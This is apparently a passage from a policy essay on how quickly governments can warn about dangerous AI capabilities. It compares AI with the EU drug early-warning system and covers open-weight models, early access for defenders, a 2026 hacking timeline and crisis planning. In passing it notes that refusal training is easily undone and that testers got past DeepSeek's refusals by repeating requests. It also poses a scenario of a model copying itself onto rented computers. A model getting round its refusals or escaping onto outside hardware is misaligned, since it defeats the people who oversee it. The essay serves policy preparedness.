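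The fast procedure allows 72 days: 28 for testing, 14 for the AI Office to decide what to do about an alert, and 30 for companies to fix their software. It would finish in time under either assumption in the table, but eight days late if the capability spread in 64 days, as it did from Fable 5.1 to Kimi.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, since regulating a model doesn't require every member state to change its criminal law. Still, it shows that speeding up decisions would help more than speeding up the science, because the scientific steps took less than a fifth of the 499 days in the 2-MMC case.

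Governments can also gain time by starting earlier. If a developer reported a capability 30 days before release, every result in the table would improve by 30 days. Under the EU code of practice, governments can lose about three weeks because of the grace period for the full Model Report.

### Open-weight models and the street market

Once a company publishes a model's parameters, governments largely lose the advantage of dealing with a known producer. Thousands of people may have copies, and nobody has a list of them. As AISI explains, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the parameters can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated their requests a few times.

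Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

The drug comparison fits open models much better than closed ones. The first evidence of misuse will probably come from victims, police and security firms, just as new drugs first show up in hospitals and seizures. Someone then has to collect their reports, work out whether the same model or tool was used in several attacks, and tell the others what to look for. The EU's network of national focal points was built for this kind of work. Restricting one product may also push users to another, as with 3-MMC and 2-MMC.

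Seizures achieve less against AI models than against drugs, though. When police seize a kilogram of powder, there is a kilogram less to sell, but confiscating a computer with a copy of the AI model Kimi on it leaves every other copy in use.

Defenders can use the copies too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. How much this difference in speed matters depends on whether defenders hear about a new danger early enough to act.

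### Warnings that let people prepare

A warning can lead to legal controls, such as a European Commission ban on a drug, or it can help other people prepare. The EU has separate arrangements for these two purposes. In 2025 the EUDA launched the European Drug Alert System alongside the older early warning system to improve preparedness for serious drug-related risks to health, society, safety and security.

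The alert system also covers known substances. If a batch of heroin turned out to contain a deadly opioid, for example, hospitals and charities would need to know quickly, even if both drugs were already illegal and a ban would add nothing.

Warnings of this kind need less proof than bans, because a needless alert mostly wastes time, while a needless ban can put someone in prison or shut down a lawful business. Still, people will ignore the alerts if too many are false. Each hospital can also decide for itself how to respond, without a minister's approval. In the formula for useful warning time, these differences shorten the assessment and remove much of the time needed to decide.

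People can also prepare for an AI capability after it is too late to control it. Once Kimi's parameters were public, no government could take them back, but a bank could still patch its software.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic used it to give selected organisations early access to Mythos in spring 2026 (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

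Anthropic chose the members, but a paper published by Aspen Digital argues that no company should make such a choice alone, because no company knows what software every power station, phone network and bank depends on. Organisations the company overlooks stay exposed, and their competitors gain an advantage. The paper calls for public rules on who qualifies, what members owe each other, and how access widens over time. Its four authors work for Comcast, an American cable and internet company that could expect to qualify, but their argument about gaps in coverage doesn't depend on who employs them.

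Executive Order 14409 is the US government's partial answer. It directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and others to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep its members from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of patches. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

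This resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it deals with software flaws rather than new model capabilities. It would tell a bank which program to update, but it might not tell anyone that a new model could now find such flaws.

Patches can help attackers. Many programs have public source code, where a fix often appears before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the change, work out what was wrong and attack anyone still running the old version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed a single click from the victim.

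The time to carry out a decision should run until users have installed the fix, not until a programmer has written it. A company can shorten this time by sending out updates sooner, but a hospital may have to test each update before installing it to make sure its equipment still works.

### What the equivalent would be for biology

Biology has no obvious equivalent of Glasswing, because the human body can't be patched like software. Vaccine researchers with early access to a model that is good at designing viruses could prepare tests and treatments for a particular pathogen, if they knew which one an attacker would choose. Even then, the work is slow. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than any of the estimated lags for open-weight models.

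AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so biological capabilities may not spread at the same speed as hacking ones.

Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also points out that government and AI companies have no established way to exchange intelligence about biological attacks. Companies and governments have long shared information about cyberattacks, which are common, but biological attacks are rare and much of the intelligence about them is secret. A company may even risk prosecution under export laws for passing on findings that could help someone build a weapon.

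She proposes a permanent centre where people with security clearance from both sides would share such information, starting with biology. Companies would report what their models can do and how suspicious users behave, but not identifiable user logs. Intelligence agencies would tell companies which threats are real. A firewall would stop regulators and prosecutors from using the reports against the companies that sent them.

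The centre would still need someone to warn, and the most useful recipients might be companies that make DNA to order, which can check what customers are buying, and public health laboratories that look for unusual infections. The centre could tell them to screen for particular sequences without publicly explaining how a model had helped to design them. This would be closer to the European Drug Alert System than to Glasswing, because most recipients would get a description of the danger but not access to the model.

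### What happened in 2026

Hacking is the first real test of whether AI warnings come in time. Researchers had worried about AI-assisted hacking for years, but the warnings grew much more urgent in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompt international warnings, and Anthropic gives defenders early access to Mythos |
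| 2 June | President Trump orders the clearinghouse, with a deadline of 2 July |
| July | AISI warns that open-weight models trail by only four to seven months in hacking |
| September | AI-assisted attacks begin a marked rise, according to the UK's cyber agency |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 24 November | The UK's cyber agency reports the rise |

The rise began about five months after the April warnings, within the lag that AISI had estimated. But the details don't support the conclusion that the new capability had spread on schedule and that criminals had started using it.

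According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The April warnings, however, were about the ability to find flaws that nobody knew about. In mid-September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in the cybersecurity newsletter *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he saw no increase in attacks using such flaws. He thought criminals had little need of them while old, unpatched flaws still worked.

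The timing doesn't fit either. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new networks, but the model's parameters came out about two months after the rise began, so the early attacks can't have relied on an open-weight model that capable. Some of the attackers may have used closed models through resold accounts, which the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure.

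The sequence shows that a public warning can come early. Defenders had roughly seven months between the release of Mythos Preview and the first open-weight model in the class of Mythos 5, and some of them started work immediately. The sequence can't show how much those defenders achieved. Glasswing's members may have fixed flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited in September, or flaws that criminals would never have looked for. An estimate would require knowing which flaws the members fixed and whether anyone later tried to exploit them.

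### Preparing without a prediction

If good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, governments might do better to improve basic defences than to watch for new capabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, that governments usually try to predict the most likely threats and prepare for those, and that AI is too unpredictable for this to work.

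The main example is the UK's planning for a pandemic. Influenza topped the country's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, so it did prepare. But its plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they worked badly against COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues would start from a wide range of possible crises and ask what a government would need in each. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for instance, the government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to switch them off. Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is. They should prioritize measures that would help in many different crises, along with cheap protection against the worst ones.

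In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government powers and abilities against their scenarios. The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the ratings came from their own team and each item was rated at most twice.

The argument works better against forecasting than against early warning. Testing the finished Mythos Preview model and alerting software makers didn't require anyone to predict its hacking ability. General readiness also isn't enough for a programmer, who needs to know which line of code to fix. Mengesha and colleagues themselves want governments to agree in advance on signposts that would make them revisit their plans, and someone has to watch for those signposts.

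How to divide the money depends largely on how long each defence takes. A software company that can fix a flaw in a week can wait for a specific warning, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers can't, because even the longest estimated lag is ten months. Stockpiling masks and building vaccine factories can't wait for a warning either, and both would be useful in any epidemic, including one unrelated to AI.
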